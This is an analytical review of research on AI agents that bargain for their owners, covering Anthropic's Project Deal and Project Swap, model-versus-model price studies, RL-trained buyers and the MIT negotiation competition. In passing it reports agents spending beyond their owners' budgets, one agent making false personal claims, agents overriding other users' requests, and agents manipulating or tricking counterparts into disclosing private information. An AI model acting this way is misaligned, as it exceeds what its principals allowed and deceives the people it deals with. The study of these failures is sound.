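Four copies of this market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees learned which only after filling in a survey on all four. In the real market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

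People in the mixed markets got Opus or Haiku at random, which allows a fair comparison. These are the estimated effects of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
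| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, but a few expensive items raised the mean to $20.05. The price effects are also averages, so it is better to compare them with the mean, of which they are about 13% and 12%. In a market the size of the real one, a typical person would buy 2.7 items and sell 2.7, so Opus would be worth roughly $14 to them, not counting any benefit from the extra deals.

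Comparing sales of the same item gives a similar result. For 44 items, Opus was the seller in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and got $35, while Opus asked $60 and got $65 after several agents bid. At least for the ruby, much of the advantage came from the opening price, as it did for the most successful seller in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

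Anthropic also reports a wider gap in average prices, with Opus sellers receiving $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. More than half of this $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in the goods sold, since the buyer's model changes the price of a given item by only about $2.45. Even the $2.45 may be too high, because although Anthropic assigned the models at random, the agents chose their own deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

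The two models worked from the same interviews, so the price gap can't come from one having more information. It mostly reflects how well they bargained, although Opus may also have made better use of what the owners said. Project Deal did not measure how much owners lost because their agents misunderstood them, but some agents made mistakes. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects this agent was acting like a person chatting online.

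The sums were small, and the participants were all volunteers from the company that makes both models. Because they were trading with colleagues, at least one asked his agent not to haggle. A business that bargains with strangers every day would have more reason to bargain hard, so the gap between strong and weak agents could be larger in those deals.

### What the owners noticed

In the survey, people rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic concludes that the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

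The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If one end of the scale meant the deal favored the buyer and the other meant it favored the seller, a strong agent's good purchases and good sales would pull the average in opposite directions. The two effects could cancel out even if people had noticed the agent's advantage in both roles.

Two other survey questions avoid this problem. Owners with Opus were 0.22 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale than owners with Haiku, but the margin of error runs from about 0.3 points less satisfied to 0.7 points more. People also ranked everything they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's result for the difference to be statistically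 significant. The survey shows that the disadvantage of having Haiku was not obvious to owners, but it could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

These people also had an unusual chance to notice, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. In an ordinary market, a person who uses an agent sees only one result, so the owner of the folding bike would know that it sold for $38 but not that another model could have got $65.

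Most participants said they would use such a service again, and 46% said they would pay for it. This may well be reasonable, because an agent that gets a mediocre price for an unwanted bike is still useful to someone who would never have listed it. But a satisfied owner has no reason to look for a better agent.

### When the instructions are exact

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied bargaining between agents that were told what their owners wanted. (They are not the group behind PieArena.) Each buyer had a budget and instructions to pay as little as possible. Each seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and both sides knew the retail price. Any loss was therefore due to weak bargaining or a failure to follow instructions.

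Nine models haggled over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Each pair negotiated every product at five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of having the weaker agent by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 negotiations that all the pairings below had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment, compared with the first row |
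|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

The average payment in the first row was $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects home sales. That column also understates the harm to sellers, because it measures revenue, not profit. Suppose the wholesale cost is 70% of the retail price. A seller that gives a 17.4% discount instead of 6.1% loses about an eighth of its revenue but almost half of its profit, which falls from about 24% of the retail price to about 13%.

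The seller's model affected the price far more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In Project Deal, the two effects were nearly equal, so which side gains more from a better model seems to depend on the market.

Total profit depended on both the profit per sale and the number of sales. GPT-4o-mini earned the most per completed sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

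Some agents also spent more than their owners allowed. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o3 in 2.7% and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. (The paper's text puts GPT-3.5 above 10%, but its results table gives the lower figure.) All the overspending happened at the three budgets below the retail price. If the overall rate gives each budget equal weight, Qwen2.5 7B overspent almost 20% of the time at those three. People with little money would therefore be most at risk.

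At the lowest budget, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was to walk away. The models that Bergemann and colleagues tested rarely failed to do so, perhaps because they had to calculate their gain before accepting a price. Weaker buyers with low budgets also tended to keep haggling after the seller named a final price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

Some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked, and sellers then raised their offers towards that figure.

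Buyers with large budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. Zhu, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with more money bargain less hard, but part of the gap comes from which negotiations are counted. A buyer with a budget 15% below the retail price needs a discount of at least 15% to stay within it, and the average leaves out any negotiation that stalls at a higher price.

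The overpayments show that a budget is a poor description of what someone wants. A person with $120 to spend on a $100 item would rather pay $90, and would usually walk away from a price of $110 if other shops sold it for $100. An agent that treats the budget as its walk-away price will accept deals its owner would refuse.

### When the agent has to guess

Anthropic's Project Swap, published in September 2026, measured how well agents understood their owners. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. A Swedish news article, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), puts the number of participants at 201.

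Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's guess at it. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order, whereas random guessing would average 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is only about a fifth of the way from random guessing to a perfect match.

The 61% figure counts these errors equally, but their harm depends on which pairs the agents got wrong. Confusing an owner's first and last choices could ruin the trade, while confusing the third and fourth does little harm.

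According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners, and less because of weak bargaining. The result was the opposite in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where the agents had exact instructions and could lose money only by bargaining badly or disobeying. The difference also reflects what the agents traded, since buyers generally agree that a lower price is better but differ in which books they enjoy.

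The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. According to Colliander, telling an agent to be ruthless raised its result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing Haiku with Opus raised it six times as much, or about 0.12.

A stronger model can help its owner this much even if a lack of information is the market's main problem. When two people want the same book, the better negotiator may get it for its owner, but the other person goes without. The market as a whole gains only if the book goes to the person who wants it more, and the agents can't arrange that without information about who that is.

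### Ruthless or considerate

In Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent would have one to take home. The ruthless agents' lead of only 0.02 suggests that the cooperative agents' owners lost little on average from this generosity, though a particular owner could still have missed out on a favourite book.

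Aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Project Deal either. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjustment for asking price, the gain was about $1 and not statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

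This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because the owners chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for hard bargaining may also own different things or set higher minimum prices. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts affected how well their agents performed. A prompt that explains what the owner would accept and why could make much more difference than a new way of saying "negotiate hard".

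### Borrowing rules from lawyers

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent should represent a person in a negotiation. According to Colliander's summary, the company wants to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. The agents might haggle over purchases, settle disputes with customer service or seek a better salary offer. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. These are ideas under discussion rather than announced policy, since the details come from unnamed people and the company declined to comment.

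The user could sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. This would make clear what the agent may do, and perhaps who is responsible if it does something else, but it would not ensure that the agent complies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some buyer agents overspent despite having explicit budgets. A payment system that rejects any price above the budget would be a more reliable safeguard.

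The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user. The agent probably wouldn't have bought the second snowboard if it had asked first. Constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so it makes sense to ask mainly when the agent is unsure what the user wants or when a mistake would be expensive. Checking in helps less with weak bargaining, because users seldom know what price a better agent would have got.

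It is also unclear how suspicious agents should be of one another without becoming "paranoid". Buyers that revealed their budgets on request were too trusting, and in the MIT competition one agent tried to trick its counterpart into disclosing private information. But an agent that disbelieves everything would also ignore honest statements about what the other side values, which it needs to find trades that benefit both.

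According to Colliander, the full report on Project Swap draws on the rules for human intermediaries. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client, since a bad deal can result from either poor bargaining or a misunderstanding of what the client wants. Standard bargaining exercises could test an agent's skill before anyone uses it, but its understanding has to be tested separately for each client. A simple test would be to ask the client to rank a few options and compare the answers with the agent's guesses, as Project Swap did.

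Unlike lawyers, who ordinarily can't represent both sides of a deal without consent, Anthropic's models represented everyone in both of its markets. If one company's model bargains for the buyer and the seller, the company's choices about how firm or generous it should be affect both. A rule telling the agent to seek a fair result may then determine how the surplus is split, without either owner's agreement.

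### Rules for the whole market

Even a loyal agent that understands its owner may be weaker than the other side's agent. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. According to Colliander, she added that the gap in bargaining power could instead widen if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and they consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources.

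An auction can make bargaining skill less important. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a book is worth $12 to someone, their agent can do no better than bid $12. A higher bid risks winning at a price above $12, while a lower one risks losing the book when it could have been bought for less than $12, and doesn't reduce the price if the agent wins. A weak model can follow this rule as well as a strong one, but either still has to know what the book is worth to the person it bids for.

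Another option is for one agent to serve everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings where people shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The settings involved coordination rather than price bargaining, where a shared agent would have to decide how much each side deserves. A shared agent seems better suited to something like the book swap, where the main task is matching people with things they want.

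Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by dealings among many agents can reach someone with the authority to put things right. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, and would prefer to divide these powers among different institutions. A right to complain would help with visible mistakes, such as buying a duplicate snowboard or going over budget. Someone other than the owner would have to check for prices that are a few dollars worse than they could have been, for instance by comparing the results that different agents get for similar goods.

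## Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar counterparts

An agent that bargains for its owner in an open market will mostly meet counterparts it has never dealt with. The counterpart may be a different model or a person, and the kind of deal may be new. The two sides may also meet again, which makes reputation matter. An agent that succeeds in one of these situations may not succeed in the others.

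### A test for pair-specific skill

If every agent bargains with every other, a table of the results can separate general skill from habits that happen to suit one counterpart. The simplest model gives each agent one skill number, *θ*, so that

share of *i* against *j* = 50% + *θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

The remainder, *e*, is specific to that pair. If the remainders are small, an agent's record against known opponents is a good guide to how it will do against new ones.

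Three invented agents illustrate the worst case. A makes no concessions until the last round. B opens with a high demand but concedes as the deadline approaches. C bases its offers partly on the other side's opening demand, then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the last round. A beats B by waiting for B to concede, B beats C because its high opening demand shifts C's offers in its favor, and C beats A because its final offer leaves A to choose between a poor deal and none.

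| Agent's share | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

All three agents average 50%, so their skill numbers are equal and predict an even split in every match. Every prediction is off by 10 points, and all the variation in the table comes from which two agents are paired.

A quick check for such circles is to subtract 50 from A's share against B, B's against C and C's against A, then add the results. If skill numbers fully explained the shares, the sum would be zero. Here it is 30.

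In a group like this, an agent's average depends on who else takes part. A would average 55% against three agents like B and one like C, but 45% against one like B and three like C, even though A itself had not changed. The ranking formula that Zhu and colleagues use for PieArena also gives each model a single skill number, so it could not represent this kind of circle.

### Five models that had not trained together

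Bergemann and colleagues' tournament among five language models is large enough for this test. Each pairing haggled over 400 products on which a deal was possible. The table shows the average percentage of the surplus that went to the buyer in completed deals.

| Buyer | Seller: o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
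| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 24.3 |
| Average | 23.0 | 27.4 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 37.1 |

Suppose the buyer's result is the average plus one fixed effect for the buyer and one for the seller. The average buyer got 37.1%. As a buyer, o3 did 10.1 points better than that, and buyers facing GPT-4.1 did 5.2 points better, so o3 should get 52.4% from GPT-4.1. It got 55.5%, and the extra 3.1 points are specific to this pairing.

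Giving each model one number for buying and another for selling accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the table, measured by squared differences from the overall average. The other 1.5% belongs to particular pairs, and some of that may be chance. A single number per model, with a fixed advantage for sellers, accounts for 87%. This figure is lower because some models are much better in one role than the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, ranked third as a buyer and last as a seller. A model's record as a buyer therefore predicts how it will do against a new seller better than it predicts how the model will do as a seller.

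A stricter test predicts each pairing from the other 24. The typical error is 2.6 points, in a table that runs from 12% to 62%, and the largest is 6 points, for o3 buying from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also rank consistently when the two roles are averaged. The order is o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model beat every model below it, though DeepSeek-V3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash only narrowly. For any three models A, B and C, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to within 4.5 points of zero.

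This is good evidence that general ability carries over between models, but the conditions favoured that result. All five models received the same bargaining advice and played the same game. None had practised the game against another model, so they could not have developed tactics suited to one partner.

Averages can also hide a rare but costly weakness. Each seller took part in 1,000 negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. GPT-4.1 accepted a losing price in 23 of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19, every time with o3 as the buyer. A test against only the other four buyers would have found no such mistakes by either seller.

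### Training against one partner and meeting another

Pair-specific tactics are more likely when an agent practises for a long time against one opponent. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the agent is a buyer with 30 billion parameters, and its practice partner was an untrained copy of the same model. For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

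*R* = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. When a deal is possible, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. Failed talks earned 0, and an offer above the budget ended the talks with a reward of −1. At each training step the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each, and training made its choices more likely when they led to a better result than the other attempts at the same product. Sixty steps came to about 30,000 negotiations.

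The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers. The seller kept refusing them, and after a period of deadlock the buyer raised its opening offers a little. Later it lowered them again and still closed about 90% of its deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this later success to better persuasion, but they did not test the trained buyer's offers without its arguments, so it may only have learned which sequences of prices this seller accepts.

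In one example from the test, a cologne had a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. The trained model opened at $10, told the seller it could go no higher than $30, and bought the cologne at that price, which gave it 79% of the surplus.

Liu and colleagues kept 128 products out of training and then ran four negotiations over each. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 for the untrained version and 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting. The seller was the same model as in training, so only the products were new. Other tests changed the seller's behaviour or replaced the seller with GPT-5.4.

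| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Practice partner | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Practice partner told to beg | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Practice partner told to insult and threaten | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Practice partner told to refuse nearly everything | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The hostile personas were short additions to the same seller's instructions, so only the last row involves a new model. The trained buyer still earned about twice as much as GPT-5.4 did there, which suggests it had learned more than the quirks of its practice partner. But it reached a deal in only 75% of talks with the new seller, down from 92% with the practice partner, while the GPT-5.4 buyer closed about 91% with both. The trained buyer apparently learned to press hard for a low price, which works against a range of sellers, but not to judge how hard it could press an unfamiliar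 one.

Some of the reported rewards may be too high. In the test with the GPT-5.4 seller, Liu and colleagues report 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share in completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, a 75% deal rate would lower the reward to 0.31. The same correction lowers the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward to 0.17, so the trained buyer still leads. With the begging seller, the correction lowers the trained buyer's reward from 0.70 to 0.54.

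Bergemann and colleagues also tested their two trained Qwen3 models against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the training. The Qwen3 models had first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, and then were trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The figures below are average shares of the surplus, in per cent, with failed talks counted as zero. Each cell gives the result before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

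| Model and role | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, buyer | 16 → 35 → 14 | 7 → 29 → 8 |
| 8 billion parameters, seller | 26 → 43 → 25 | 17 → 37 → 18 |
| 14 billion parameters, buyer | 23 → 32 → 21 | 12 → 24 → 12 |
| 14 billion parameters, seller | 38 → 29 → 40 | 31 → 25 → 36 |

The skills the models learned by imitation worked about as well against either opponent. The exception was the larger seller, which became so selective that it reached a deal in fewer than half of its negotiations with either one. Imitation helped most on cheap goods, where the buyers had been weakest. On the cheapest fifth of products, the smaller buyer's share in completed deals with o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to scale their offers to an item's value, which is useful with any counterpart.

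These results are weaker evidence about whether skill gained through reinforcement learning carries over, because the models had gained almost no advantage over GPT-4.1 that they could lose against a new opponent. GPT-4.1 was the practice partner only during the reinforcement learning stage. After that stage, both models as buyers and the smaller one as a seller did no better against GPT-4.1 than before any training.

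Differences in the rewards may help explain why similar training worked so much better for Liu and colleagues. Their buyer's reward depended on the price, with penalties for breaking the rules. In the other study, up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from valid commands and consistent offers. The models and opponents also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

### Knowing what the counterpart wants

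A skilled negotiator also adapts to each counterpart. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adapt when they have good information about the other side. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and each side's score ran from 0 for the worst contract it could accept to 1 for its ideal.

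| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer gained almost nothing from having more information. When the seller had more information, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell, although the seller's loss could be due to chance. These averages apparently cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, giving the seller more information helped neither side, as the buyer's score goes from 0.57 to 0.56 and the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

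The models had understood what they read. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each side's beliefs from its private reasoning. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of an informed buyer's beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct. The sellers used what they had read mainly to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the car model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior got little or no more money in return, with final prices differing by less than $1,000.

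Final prices depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides, before every offer, to state what they would give and what they wanted in return. Deals became no more efficient. Among informed pairs, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, though the rise could be due to chance.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) similarly reports that people adjusted their offers to the situation and the opponent, while four language models started at one extreme of the possible range regardless of which side had the stronger position.

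This may partly explain why one or two skill numbers predict the tournament results so well. A model that bargains in much the same way with everyone will have a stable ranking. It will also miss gains that a more adaptable negotiator would find, and a counterpart that learns its habits could exploit them. But the car experiment used two copies of one model, so it does not show how well a stronger model would use the same information.

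### When the market changes

An agent can also fail with familiar counterparts if the rules around the negotiation change. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which nine programs acted as shippers, which need goods moved, and nine as carriers, which move them. Every shipper haggled over price with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier, based on the shippers' preference for low prices and the carriers' preference for high ones. A carrier could therefore agree on a good price and still lose the job to a rival.

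The nine programs used methods including hand-written rules, a search over possible offers, mathematical optimization, imitation and reinforcement learning. One reinforcement learner had practised in isolated negotiations, and the other had competed with rivals for the same customer. The table shows the share of rounds in which a carrier found a customer and its average earnings relative to the normal price of the route. A carrier without a customer earned zero.

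| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in isolation | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Reinforcement learning with rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Optimization | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Simplest fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The learner trained in isolation earned the most of the nine carriers when carriers were scarce, but only the fifth most when shippers were scarce. It had trained without competition from other carriers and had learned to hold out for a high price, which works well unless the shipper has a cheaper offer elsewhere. Unfamiliar opponents do not explain the drop, because it had practised against five of the same kinds of program that it met in the tournament.

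The learner trained with rivals almost always found a customer, but so did the simplest rules, and its earnings were low. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced the low earnings to an input that describes how the agent's other negotiations are going. The input never varied during training, so the agent could not learn to use it. As a shipper, the agent opened close to the highest price it was allowed to pay, and in one round the researchers examined, its counterparts accepted at once. Even when shippers were scarce, it earned no more as a carrier than the learner trained in isolation, which got few jobs but made far more on them.

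The researchers also put nine language models, one at a time, into a smaller version of the market. Each model competed against three fixed programs on the same side of the market, and the researchers compared their earnings. Against the two strongest programs, the models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Against the program with the simplest rules, they did worse in 10 of 18 and better in 4. Two of those four better results came from models that often failed to make a valid move or respond in time. Failing to act earned them nothing, but the simplest program lost money on average when it played as a carrier.

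These were open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, from families released in 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The conditions also suited the specialised programs, which only needed to choose prices within a known range. One of the largest models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, usually exceeded the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics card, so it got a customer or carrier in only about 3% of rounds. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper in the comparison, $1,264, but the difference from the best fixed program's $1,163 was not statistically significant.

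### Instructions that met many unknown agents

The largest test with unknown opponents was the MIT competition, in which people wrote instructions for negotiation agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), the early report, covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. The later published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

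Entrants practised on the sale of a lamp. The organizers then tested their agents on the sale of a table, which entrants had not seen, so that entrants could find out whether they had tuned their instructions too closely to the lamp. Before the final, entrants could also practise on a lease between a landlord and a tenant. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other over the lease, a job and the sale of a chair. The job and the chair were new to entrants, so their instructions had to work in unfamiliar scenarios as well as with unknown opponents.

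All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the competition tested whether instructions carry over to counterparts with different instructions, but not to counterparts running on different models. Another model might respond differently to the same friendly or forceful message.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and related warmth and dominance to the results. Warm agents reached more deals, whether they negotiated over price alone or over several issues. With several issues, they also created more total value and earned more points for themselves. Among completed deals alone, however, warm agents earned fewer points than colder ones and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals.

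Warm agents apparently did better because fewer of their talks broke down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm agent closes 90% of its talks at 48 points each, a cold one closes 70% at 55, and failed talks score zero. The cold agent gets more from each deal, but it averages only 38.5 points over all its talks, compared with 43.2 for the warm one. An entry designed to win by ruthless tactics had this problem, because other agents kept walking away from it.

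An agent can also combine the two qualities. One successful agent was instructed to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it had learned to get as much as it could from the deal. The overall winner worked out its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. Some entrants also did well by manipulating the other model, but this may not work on people or on better-protected models.

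The entrants chose their own instructions, so warmth may not have caused all of these differences. People who write friendly instructions might also write clearer ones. To test warmth alone, a researcher could add or remove friendly wording at random while leaving the rest of each entry unchanged.

### People

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bergemann and colleagues tested their trained agents against people, and the freight market had no human participants. This matters because the 2017 agents and one of the models that Liao and colleagues trained did worse with people than expected from their results against a practice partner.

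The 30-billion-parameter buyer has a similar weakness. It gets good prices by opening very low and conceding little, and it already closed fewer deals with an unfamiliar model. A person might take a $10 offer for a $70 cologne as an insult and stop replying. Researchers could test this by paying people to act as sellers, letting them keep what they earn, and assigning them at random to the trained buyer or GPT-5.4. They would have to count failed talks as zero when comparing the two.

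The MIT competition did include people. By the time of the early report, 259 of them had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents and rated the experience. Their ratings correlated at 0.54 with the agents' ratings, so counterparts that agents rated highly were often rated highly by people too. But these ratings don't measure who got the better deal. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations with people per agent, and they had only about six.

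### Repeated dealings

Almost all of these tests treat each negotiation as the last between the parties, so a counterpart's resentment hurts a hard bargainer only if it makes the talks fail on the spot. In practice, a resentful supplier or customer can decide not to come back, or can start the next negotiation with a tougher demand.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that after every deal there is a probability *d* that the counterpart never returns. The expected number of deals is 1 ÷ *d*, so if each deal creates the same surplus, the total gain is

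agent's share ÷ *d*

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained got 84% of the surplus per completed deal with its practice partner, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. Over repeated deals, the trained buyer would still earn more as long as it lost sellers less than 1.9 times as often as GPT-5.4 did. If GPT-5.4 lost 5% of its sellers after each deal and the trained buyer lost 10%, GPT-5.4 would earn slightly more in the long run. Its total would be 8.8 times the surplus available in one deal, compared with 8.4 times for the trained buyer. These loss rates are invented, because neither study measured anything like them.

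Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents with that of cooperative programs in Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980. Those programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player is tempted to betray the other. But they played each other repeatedly and could punish a betrayal in the next round. In the MIT competition, an agent could punish a ruthless counterpart only by walking away from the current deal. Counterparts' ratings afterwards may indicate who would be willing to deal again, but they did not affect later negotiations. A direct test would let agents remember earlier deals and choose their partners, then compare total earnings over many rounds.
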